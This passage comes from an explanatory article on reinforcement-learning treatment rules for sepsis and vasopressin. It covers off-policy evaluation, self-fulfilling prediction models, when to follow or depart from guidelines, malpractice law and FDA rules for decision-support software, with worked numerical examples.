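4. They set a reward of +100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying. In each state, the program chose the action with the highest expected value.

The value of an action is an average over the states it may lead to:

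value of an action = sum over next states of [probability × (reward there + 0.99 × value of that state)]

Suppose that 60% of patients given extra fluid move to a state worth 80 and 40% to a state worth −20, so the value of extra fluid is about 40. If 70% of patients given a vasopressor move to the better state, its value is about 50 and the program selects it. But those percentages come from patients whose doctors chose the treatment. If the doctors gave vasopressors to patients who looked stronger in ways the 48 variables don't capture, the program will count their recovery as an effect of the drug.

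Komorowski and colleagues tested the finished rule on 79,073 stays in other intensive care units. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Deaths were lowest when the doctors' doses matched the rule's, and rose as the doses moved away in either direction.

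That last comparison is a concordance study that uses a learned rule instead of a guideline, so it has the same weakness as the hospital studies. A patient who needs far more vasopressor than the rule's dose is probably sicker than other patients in the same state.

Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because further treatment seems futile, and a program trained on the records without that information would treat the decision as an attempt to save the patient. The researchers therefore excluded patients who died soon after doctors stopped their vasopressors. This was reasonable, but it also excluded any deaths caused by stopping the drug, which could make stopping look safer than it is.

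### Judging a rule that nobody has used

The 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new rule would perform from the records of patients whom doctors treated differently. The usual method gives more weight to patients whose treatment fits the new rule. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) gives the basic formula for N patients with rewards R and weights w:

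estimated value = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) ÷ N

A patient's weight is a product with one factor for every decision:

factor = (new rule's probability of choosing the recorded action) ÷ (doctors' probability of choosing it)

For example, doctors give a drug to 20 of 100 similar patients. Sixteen of those 20 survive, as do 56 of the other 80, so overall survival is 72%. A new rule would give everyone the drug. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and each untreated patient gets 0. The estimated survival under the new rule is (5 × 16) ÷ 100 = 80%.

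The estimate for all 100 patients therefore depends on 20 of them. The formula can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, so the estimate is correct only if those 20 were as ill as the rest.

The number of usable records falls quickly as the number of decisions per patient grows. The table shows how many of 1,000 patients received exactly the care that a new rule recommends, assuming that doctors' agreement with the rule at one decision doesn't depend on their agreement at the others.

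| Doctors' agreement with the rule at each decision | After 1 decision | After 5 decisions | After 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 590 | 349 |
| 80% | 800 | 328 | 107 |
| 50% | 500 | 31 | 1 |

In the AI Clinician study, a patient with a full 72 hours of data had 18 four-hour blocks. If treatment matched a new rule in 80% of blocks, and each block were independent, only 18 of 1,000 such patients would match the rule throughout. Real blocks aren't independent, so more patients may match. But off-policy evaluation relies most on the patients whose treatment most closely followed the rule, and there are fewer of them the more the rule differs from current practice. Its estimates are therefore least reliable for the rules that would change care the most.

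Researchers can make the estimate steadier by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N, though this can bias it. Komorowski and colleagues did this, and also calculated the weights as if their rule's recommended treatment would be given only 99% of the time, so that a single mismatch didn't reduce a patient's weight to zero. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that even the more elaborate methods depend on how many records have substantial weight. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* tried four modern methods on sepsis records and found all of them unreliable for that problem.

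Researchers can measure the loss with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the example with 20 treated patients, the effective sample size is 100² ÷ 500 = 20. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) applied this measure to a learned rule for preventing clots after a stroke. The records of 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21% of the total, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. One patient's weight reached 980 trillion.

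The same researchers estimated the rule's value in two ways. The estimates differed by 0.055, well above the researchers' limit of 0.02. After they adjusted the reward for confounding, the difference shrank to 0.007. This is reassuring about the calculation, but both estimates come from the same records and could still be wrong.

### When to start vasopressin

Doctors treating septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, usually begin with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested the resulting rule on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

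| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the learned rule for starting vasopressin in septic shock (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 µg/kg/min, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. A grader that used this threshold would often mark the rule's advice as too early, and if the rule is right, it would be penalising advice that saves lives.

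The rule may well save fewer lives than the odds ratio suggests. Sicker patients tend to start vasopressin later in their decline, at higher norepinephrine doses. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, reports that patients who started at higher doses were more likely to die, and attributes this to the severity of their illness rather than the timing of the drug. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for the norepinephrine dose, organ failure and other recorded signs, but not for the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control.

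To explain the whole result, a hidden variable would have to be linked to both matching the rule and survival by a factor of about 1.46. A well-controlled infection could plausibly have links that strong. At one hospital group, adjusting for hospital and unit characteristics gave a similar estimate, but its interval just included no effect (0.87, 0.75 to 1.01).

The result also depended on the researchers' choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour blocks, gave every part of the reward equal weight or made the program value later rewards less. But they also ran two checks in which a real effect was implausible, and found no significant association in either. One tested whether matching the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours.

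Another weakness is the reward, which combined deaths in hospital with four short-term signals: blood pressure, blood lactate, an organ failure score and the norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so a rule that starts it early can earn more reward even if no extra patients survive. The same problem appeared in CAST, where drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

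Earlier trials show a similar gap between intermediate measures and survival. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, reports that vasopressin and related drugs reduced patients' need for other vasopressors, but the evidence that they reduced deaths was of low certainty (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04). It advises caution because the new study found a larger benefit than the earlier trials suggest.

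Those trials mostly tested whether to add vasopressin, so they don't show when to start it. In one of them, patients with less severe shock appeared to benefit. After 28 days, 26.5% of those on vasopressin had died, compared with 35.7% on placebo (p = 0.05, according to *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors*). A subgroup result of borderline significance is weak evidence, but together with the learned rule it makes early vasopressin worth testing.

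### Practices that looked good in the records

Records of patient outcomes have supported practices that later failed in trials, including menopausal hormones to prevent heart disease and early glycoprotein inhibitors for heart attacks. A system trained on such records in 1995 could have recommended hormones to protect the heart. More records would have reduced the influence of chance and made the system more confident, but they would not have removed the differences between women who chose hormones and women who didn't.

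Kaul and Khurshid's check against trials would have exposed this error after 2002, when the hormone trial's results came out. Before then, developers could have tested the system only on other questions. A system that correctly predicts the results of many trials deserves more trust on a new question, but accurate predictions about blood-pressure drugs may be weak evidence that it will be right about a treatment patients choose for themselves.

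Outcome data can also be missing or end too early. The AI Clinician was trained to improve 90-day survival, but the researchers had to test it on hospital deaths because the second database recorded no others. The vasopressin study had no information on how well survivors could think or look after themselves. A reward based on hospital deaths counts treatment as a success even if the patient leaves severely disabled or dies a week after discharge.

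Some measures track the wrong outcome even when they are complete. Kaul and Khurshid cite software that looks for polyps during a colonoscopy. Finding as many as possible isn't necessarily best for patients, because some polyps grow too slowly to cause harm and removing them carries risks. A developer would need to reward the software for fewer cancers and complications, which take years to appear, rather than for finding more polyps.

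### Predictions that make themselves come true

A model that accurately predicts patients' outcomes can lead doctors to make those outcomes worse. It can then look even more accurate than before, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023). Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital tries to spare patients needless side effects by treating only those predicted to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though it would have helped them because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

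The numbers below are invented.

| | Patients | Alive at six months if everyone is treated | Alive at six months if the hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUC | | 0.65 | 0.75 |

AUC, a standard score for prediction models, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. When the hospital follows the model, its AUC improves because the two groups now differ more, even though twenty more people die.

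A useful model can also appear inaccurate. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors treat them successfully, many of the predicted heart attacks never occur. The model's score then falls, and a hospital that looks only at the score might withdraw a tool that was saving lives.

Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual outcomes. In the example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but 20% of these patients now survive at the hospital, so the model would fail this check. But if the developers then retrain it on the new records, it will learn to predict 20%, and withholding treatment will seem even more justified. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in the setting they studied, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it hasn't changed any outcomes, so it was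 useless for treatment decisions.

Their proofs cover a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups, but the risk extends beyond that case. Doctors already use scores to avoid aggressive treatment of small cell lung cancer in patients with a poor outlook. A system trained on those patients' records could learn that they die early without learning how many would have lived longer with treatment.

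### Trying the rules on patients

Researchers have begun to try reinforcement learning on patients. *Insulin4RL* (2026) cites a 2023 proof-of-concept trial in which Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite REINFORCE, a trial in which a learning system tailored messages encouraging people to take their medicines. Blood sugar is a surrogate and taking medicine is a process measure, so neither is a patient outcome.

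*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment on how the AI Clinician's advice affects doctors' prescribing in 24 patient scenarios. Such experiments can show whether doctors would follow the advice, but not whether following it helps. The developers of the vasopressin rule haven't tested it prospectively, and they call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah says the vasopressin study doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions.

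A trial of the vasopressin rule is feasible. About 41% of the patients in the external records died in hospital. If following the rule lowered their odds of death by 19%, about 36% would die. To detect that difference with 80% power, investigators would need to assign roughly 1,500 patients to the rule and 1,500 to usual care. If the true effect is closer to the 5% relative reduction in the earlier trials, they would need about 9,000 in each group.

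## When to follow a guideline and when to depart from it

Until investigators run more trials of this kind, developers have to decide how closely a system should follow guidelines that are sometimes wrong. A calculation shows how often a guideline can be wrong before following it more closely stops helping.

### How often a guideline can be wrong

Suppose a share q of a guideline's recommendations are wrong. Compared with the care patients would otherwise receive, following a wrong recommendation does an average harm h, and following any other brings an average benefit b. Harm and benefit are in the same unit, such as deaths per 1,000 patients.

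average effect of following one more recommendation = (1 − q) × b − q × h

This is positive when q is less than b ÷ (b + h).

| Harm of a wrong recommendation, compared with the benefit of a right one | Closer adherence helps if the share of wrong recommendations is below |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 91% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Three times | 25% |
| Nine times | 10% |

In the three audits of medical journals, 13% to 40% of tests of established practice ended in reversal. If a wrong recommendation did as much harm as a right one did good, closer adherence to guidelines would help on average even at 40%. If it did three times as much harm, closer adherence would help at 13%, make almost no difference at 24% and do damage at 40%.

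Most reversed practices turn out to have no benefit rather than to do net harm, and Qureshi classed only 19% as harmful. Suppose the harm from those practices is twice the benefit of a good practice, and the harm from the useless ones, through side effects and wasted time, is a tenth of that benefit. The average harm from a wrong recommendation is then 0.46 times the benefit of a good one, so closer adherence helps as long as fewer than 68% of recommendations are wrong.

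This average can hide a disaster. A guideline that easily passes the test could still include advice as harmful as tight glucose control.

The model also assumes that doctors neglect right and wrong recommendations equally often. If they neglect the wrong ones more often, software that closes the gap will do less good than the formula predicts. For example, if 100 of 1,000 recommended actions are wrong, and doctors carry out 60% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, they leave out 430 actions, of which 70 are wrong. The relevant q is then 16% instead of 10%.

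### Why a fallible guideline doesn't justify departing from it

Knowing that some recommendations are wrong helps only if a system can identify which ones. Suppose a system flags 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, and departs from every recommendation it flags. The table shows the results for 100 recommendations, where one unit is the benefit of one right recommendation.

| | One in ten is wrong | Four in ten are wrong |
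|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations flagged | 6 of 10 | 24 of 40 |
| Right recommendations flagged | 9 of 90 | 6 of 60 |
| Departures that are correct | 6 of 15 (40%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Net effect, equal stakes | 6 − 9 = −3 | 24 − 6 = +18 |
| Net effect, harm three times the benefit | 18 − 9 = +9 | 72 − 6 = +66 |
| Net effect, harm one tenth of the benefit | 0.6 − 9 = −8.4 | 2.4 − 6 = −3.6 |

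The system detects errors equally well in both columns. With equal stakes, its departures help patients overall only when more than about one in seven recommendations is wrong. In the last row, its departures harm patients overall even when 80% of them are correct, because dropping a good treatment does much more harm than dropping a useless one does good.

The figures of 60% and 10% are invented. Nobody has measured how well a medical AI can pick out wrong recommendations before a trial exposes them.

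The record of reversals also supports departing from a guideline only to do less, not to replace a doubtful recommendation with something newer or more aggressive. A system that proposes early vasopressin, for example, needs separate evidence that the treatment works.

### Which base rate applies

Nobody knows what share of recommendations is wrong at each level of evidence. Cardiology recommendations lasted longer when several trials backed them, but a committee's revision doesn't test whether the treatment works. The audits also mostly cover practices that somebody already doubted.

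The rates in the next table are therefore guesses, chosen to show how much the level of evidence could matter. The system is the same as before.

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Assumed share wrong | Departures that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Several consistent trials | 5% | 24% |
| One trial, or observational studies | 15% | 51% |
| Expert opinion on a disputed treatment | 35% | 76% |

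A real system would probably do worse in the last row, because it would have fewer studies from which to spot a mistake. If it flagged only 40% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones, 52% of its departures would be correct.

The grade "expert opinion" covers very different kinds of advice, including some that is almost certainly right, such as looking for reversible causes of a dangerous heart rhythm. A high grade can mislead too, as it did for tight glucose control, so a developer should assume a higher error rate when the grade rests on a single hospital's trial.

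### The case for guidelines as the default

When advice cites a guideline, a clinician can look up the recommendation's grade and usually the studies behind it, and can see whether the patient fits the recommendation. To check the learned vasopressin rule in the same way, the clinician would need the hospital records and the reward used to train it, and would need to know how the researchers chose to divide time into steps.

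Other people can also contest a guideline, and its publisher has to answer for it. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) discusses Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America, an American case in which laboratory professionals' societies had written guidelines that would have made it harder to sue their members. The court found the guidelines untrustworthy because the societies had moved from science into litigation policy. If a developer had trained a model to favor those members in the same way, a patient's lawyer would have had much more trouble discovering it.

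Many guidelines fall short of this ideal. In *A Bridge Too Far*, Stewart and Peck (2025) cite a count of nearly 3,000 guidelines from more than 350 organisations, and complain of conflicting recommendations and conflicts of interest. Panels can also conceal disagreement, as the American cardiology societies do when they delete a failed recommendation without a minority report. The case for following a guideline by default is therefore strongest when it is named and dated, and its panel has published its evidence and its members' interests.

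### What malpractice law rewards

American law gives doctors another reason to stay close to guidelines. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "restatements" of the law that courts often consult but don't have to follow. In 2024 its members approved the first restatement devoted to medical malpractice.

Courts have traditionally judged care by what most doctors do. Under the restatement, the test is whether the care was reasonable, as the physician and lawyer Daniel Aaron explains in Medical Economics' *The new standard for medical malpractice* (2025). Aaron says that a practice followed by only 20% of doctors might be legitimate, so a doctor can more safely act on new evidence before most colleagues do.

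Under section 6(b) of the restatement, a doctor can use compliance with a relevant and authoritative guideline to rebut a claim of negligence, and a jury can find the care acceptable on that evidence alone. A patient who shows that the doctor departed from a guideline still needs an expert's support to prove negligence.

Hall illustrates this with mammograms. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel created by the health department, advises that women without a raised risk don't need one more often than every two years. The American Cancer Society recommends one every year. A doctor tells a low-risk patient that yearly screening isn't necessary, and 20 months after her last mammogram she learns that she has stage 3 breast cancer. If she sues, the doctor can rely on the Task Force's advice to get the case to a jury without an expert witness, but her claim fails if she has only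 the Cancer Society's advice and no expert.

Hall explains the difference by saying that several approaches are often reasonable for the same patient and that guidelines often describe ideal care rather than the minimum a doctor owes. Stewart and Peck, who advised on the restatement and have long represented patients, call the rule a shield for doctors that patients can't use as a sword. They also object that nobody can cross-examine a document. Hall replies that compliance is never conclusive and that a patient's experts can still attack the guideline.

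Had the rule applied to intensive care in 2008, a doctor who ordered tight glucose control would have had a ready defence. A doctor who kept the looser target wouldn't have been negligent for that reason alone, but might have had to pay an expert to defend the decision. The law allows good departures but makes them more expensive to defend. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) expect many courts to keep relying heavily on the old test of prevailing practice for now.

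A hospital can therefore have sound legal reasons to buy an AI that follows guidelines, whether or not its patients do better. Section 6(b) is about doctors and other providers, and people still dispute who should be responsible for an AI's mistakes. In October 2026, provider groups urged the FDA to hold the makers of generative AI devices responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

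### What the FDA asks of decision-support software

Some decision-support software counts as a medical device under American law, and the FDA regulates it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month, explains which software doesn't count. It has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
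2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records, published studies or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients remains a device. So does software for urgent decisions, because clinicians wouldn't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. Because starting vasopressin is an urgent decision, the learned rule for it would probably fail the fourth criterion.

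None of the criteria requires evidence that patients do better. Under these rules, a program that recommended compression stockings to stroke patients in 2008 and cited the guideline could have avoided FDA review.

Citing guidelines makes the criteria easier to meet, because the FDA counts guidelines among "well-understood and accepted sources". For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that uses guidelines to draft a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings. It would still oversee the software if it used information that nobody could trace to accepted sources.

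But the FDA also accepts a program that ranks approved cancer drugs by outcomes reported in clinical studies, as long as it identifies the studies, summarises their strength and explains the ranking. A system that reports graded evidence could therefore qualify even when its advice differs from a guideline.

The 2026 revision also makes it easier for software to give a single answer. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA had previously required software to offer several options, and critics said this forced developers to invent choices where guidelines supported one best option. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency hasn't defined how developers should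 judge whether only one option is appropriate. A developer might assume that the guideline's choice is the only appropriate one and present a panel's opinion as if there were no alternative.

The rules for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the discussion paper proposes evaluating these devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards evaluate doctors. A device's maker would first run it on benchmark tests, then confirm the results in a more realistic setting, for instance by using real patients' data, running the device silently alongside clinicians, or conducting a prospective study.

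Lenz objects that the paper doesn't explain how developers should determine the standards a device must meet. That leaves open whether a benchmark should reward agreement with guidelines or correct predictions of patient outcomes. Taylor reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years.

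### Would identical advice hide mistakes?

If every hospital used the same AI, doctors might all treat a condition the same way, and nobody would see how patients fare on the alternative. To estimate the size of this loss, suppose 10,000 patients a year have a condition that kills about 10% of them, and researchers use the records to compare those whose care followed a recommendation with those whose care didn't.

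| Share treated as recommended | Patients treated differently | Margin of error for the difference in death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 57%, as in the Australian survey | 4,300 | ±1.2 points |
| 90% | 1,000 | ±2.0 points |
| 99% | 100 | ±5.9 points |

Confounding would probably get worse too, because the last 100 patients would be unusual people whose doctors had a strong reason to depart from the advice.

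However, records from varied practice have often misled researchers, as they did about hormones and heart disease. Randomised trials exposed most of the mistakes described in the earlier sections, and in a trial the investigators create the variation in treatment themselves. If they randomised 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, the margin of error would be ±3.7 points. That is wider than the margin from today's varied records, but the result would be free of confounding by indication.

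Variation in practice does help such trials happen. Investigators need doctors who doubt the standard treatment and will withhold it from some patients. The intensive care doctors in Australia and New Zealand who hadn't adopted tight glucose control could join a trial without giving up a treatment they believed in. If a shared AI persuaded everyone, fewer doctors would doubt the standard treatment. Doctors would also face less legal pressure. Aaron told Medical Economics that courts are unlikely to find a doctor liable for something every doctor does.

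Current software is far from making care uniform. It usually raises adherence to guidelines only slightly, and clinicians act on only part of its advice. If software carried out decisions itself, or if many products relied on the same underlying model, a mistake would reach most patients at once, leaving few differently treated patients whose outcomes could reveal it.

### Designs that combine guidelines with other evidence

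Developers can choose a design that falls between copying guidelines and ignoring them. The table compares five such designs on three cases: tight glucose control in 2008, SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure in 2022, and the 87-year-old woman whose swollen feet were a side effect of diltiazem.

| Design | Glucose control | SGLT2 inhibitors | Side effect of diltiazem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight advice by level of evidence | Little help, since societies graded the evidence A | No help, since the guideline didn't yet recommend them | No help |
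| Use living guidelines | Could spread the mistake faster and correct it sooner | Helps | No help |
| State disagreement openly | Helps if the system reports the failed repeat trial | Helps if it reports the new trials | No help |
| Explain departures for individual patients | Helps for patients unlike those in the first trial | Some help | Helps |
| Randomise where evidence is weak | Helps, as NICE-SUGAR did | Unnecessary after the trials | No help |

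Weighting recommendations by level of evidence would change how developers score a system. With equal stakes, the expected value of following a recommendation is 1 − 2q. At the error rates assumed earlier, that is 0.9 for advice backed by several trials and 0.3 for opinion on a disputed treatment. Suppose a test has ten recommendations of each kind. One system matches all ten trial-backed recommendations and five of the opinions, while another matches five trial-backed recommendations and all ten opinions. Both score 75% without weights, but when each recommendation is weighted by its expected value, they score 87.5% and 62.5%.

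Weighting recommendations by grade alone would undervalue advice that is obviously right but that nobody will ever test, so a developer should also consider how badly a patient could suffer if the system ignored it.

Living guidelines, such as NICE's for COVID-19, are updated sooner after new evidence appears. A system that looks up the current text could pass on a change within days. But fast updates can also spread results that don't hold up. A living guideline in 2001 might have adopted tight glucose control soon after the first Leuven trial. A panel could require other hospitals to repeat a surprising result before adopting it, though patients would then wait longer whenever the first trial was right.

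Even a timely update can fail, because models sometimes misapply new evidence they have been given. A hospital could reduce this risk by showing clinicians the guideline panel's own wording, with its date, next to the AI's summary.

**Stating disagreement openly** suits cases like the mammogram example. The system would give both organisations' advice, explain how much an extra screening might help or harm, and ask what matters most to the patient. It shouldn't do this for every question, because a long list of opinions is hard to use in a short appointment. It also shouldn't present two positions as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one, as with the safety of the MMR vaccine.

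**An explained departure** applies to one patient and usually doesn't imply that the guideline is wrong. Examples are the woman on diltiazem and the heart failure patients whose low blood pressure kept them below the full dose. The system should name the recommendation, the fact about the patient that changes the answer, and the evidence for the alternative. If the reason for departing would apply to every patient with the condition, the departure is a challenge to the guideline itself, and the calculation about flags applies.

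An explanation alone isn't much protection, since a language model can write a plausible one for a bad idea. The Nigerian health workers also struggled to pick out the model's better suggestions. A hospital could log departures from the guideline and have specialists judge a sample of them without knowing which plan came from the software, as the panel in Bangkok did.

**Randomising where evidence is weak** is the only one of the five designs that produces new evidence about whether a treatment works. Suppose doctors give a recommended drug to 100,000 patients a year. If the recommendation is right, the drug lowers the death rate from 10% to 9%, and if it is wrong, the drug raises it to 11%. A trial with 80% power needs about 27,000 patients, half of whom go without the drug. The table assumes that the trial's result is correct and that doctors act on it.

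| | 35% chance that the advice is wrong | 5% chance that the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved each year without a trial | 300 | 900 |
| Expected lives lost during the trial by withholding the drug | about 40 | about 120 |
| Expected lives saved each year after the trial | 650 | 950 |

In the first column, the trial's benefits outweigh its cost within weeks of doctors acting on the result. In the second, this takes more than two years, and investigators would struggle to justify asking patients to go without a drug that almost certainly works.

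Software could make such trials cheaper by finding eligible patients when their doctors are choosing a treatment and inviting those doctors to take part. It shouldn't vary its advice in secret. An ethics committee would have to approve the trial, patients would normally have to consent, and the doctor would have to find both options acceptable. Somebody would also have to follow the patients long enough to record the outcomes that matter to them.

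An AI could help investigators choose what to test by flagging guideline recommendations that may be wrong. If 35% of a group of recommendations were wrong, the system that flags 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones would be right about three-quarters of the time when it flagged one. A mistaken flag would still deprive some patients in the trial of a useful treatment, but a monitoring board could stop the trial early if they began to do worse. If the system had instead changed its advice everywhere, there would be no comparison group to reveal the mistake.
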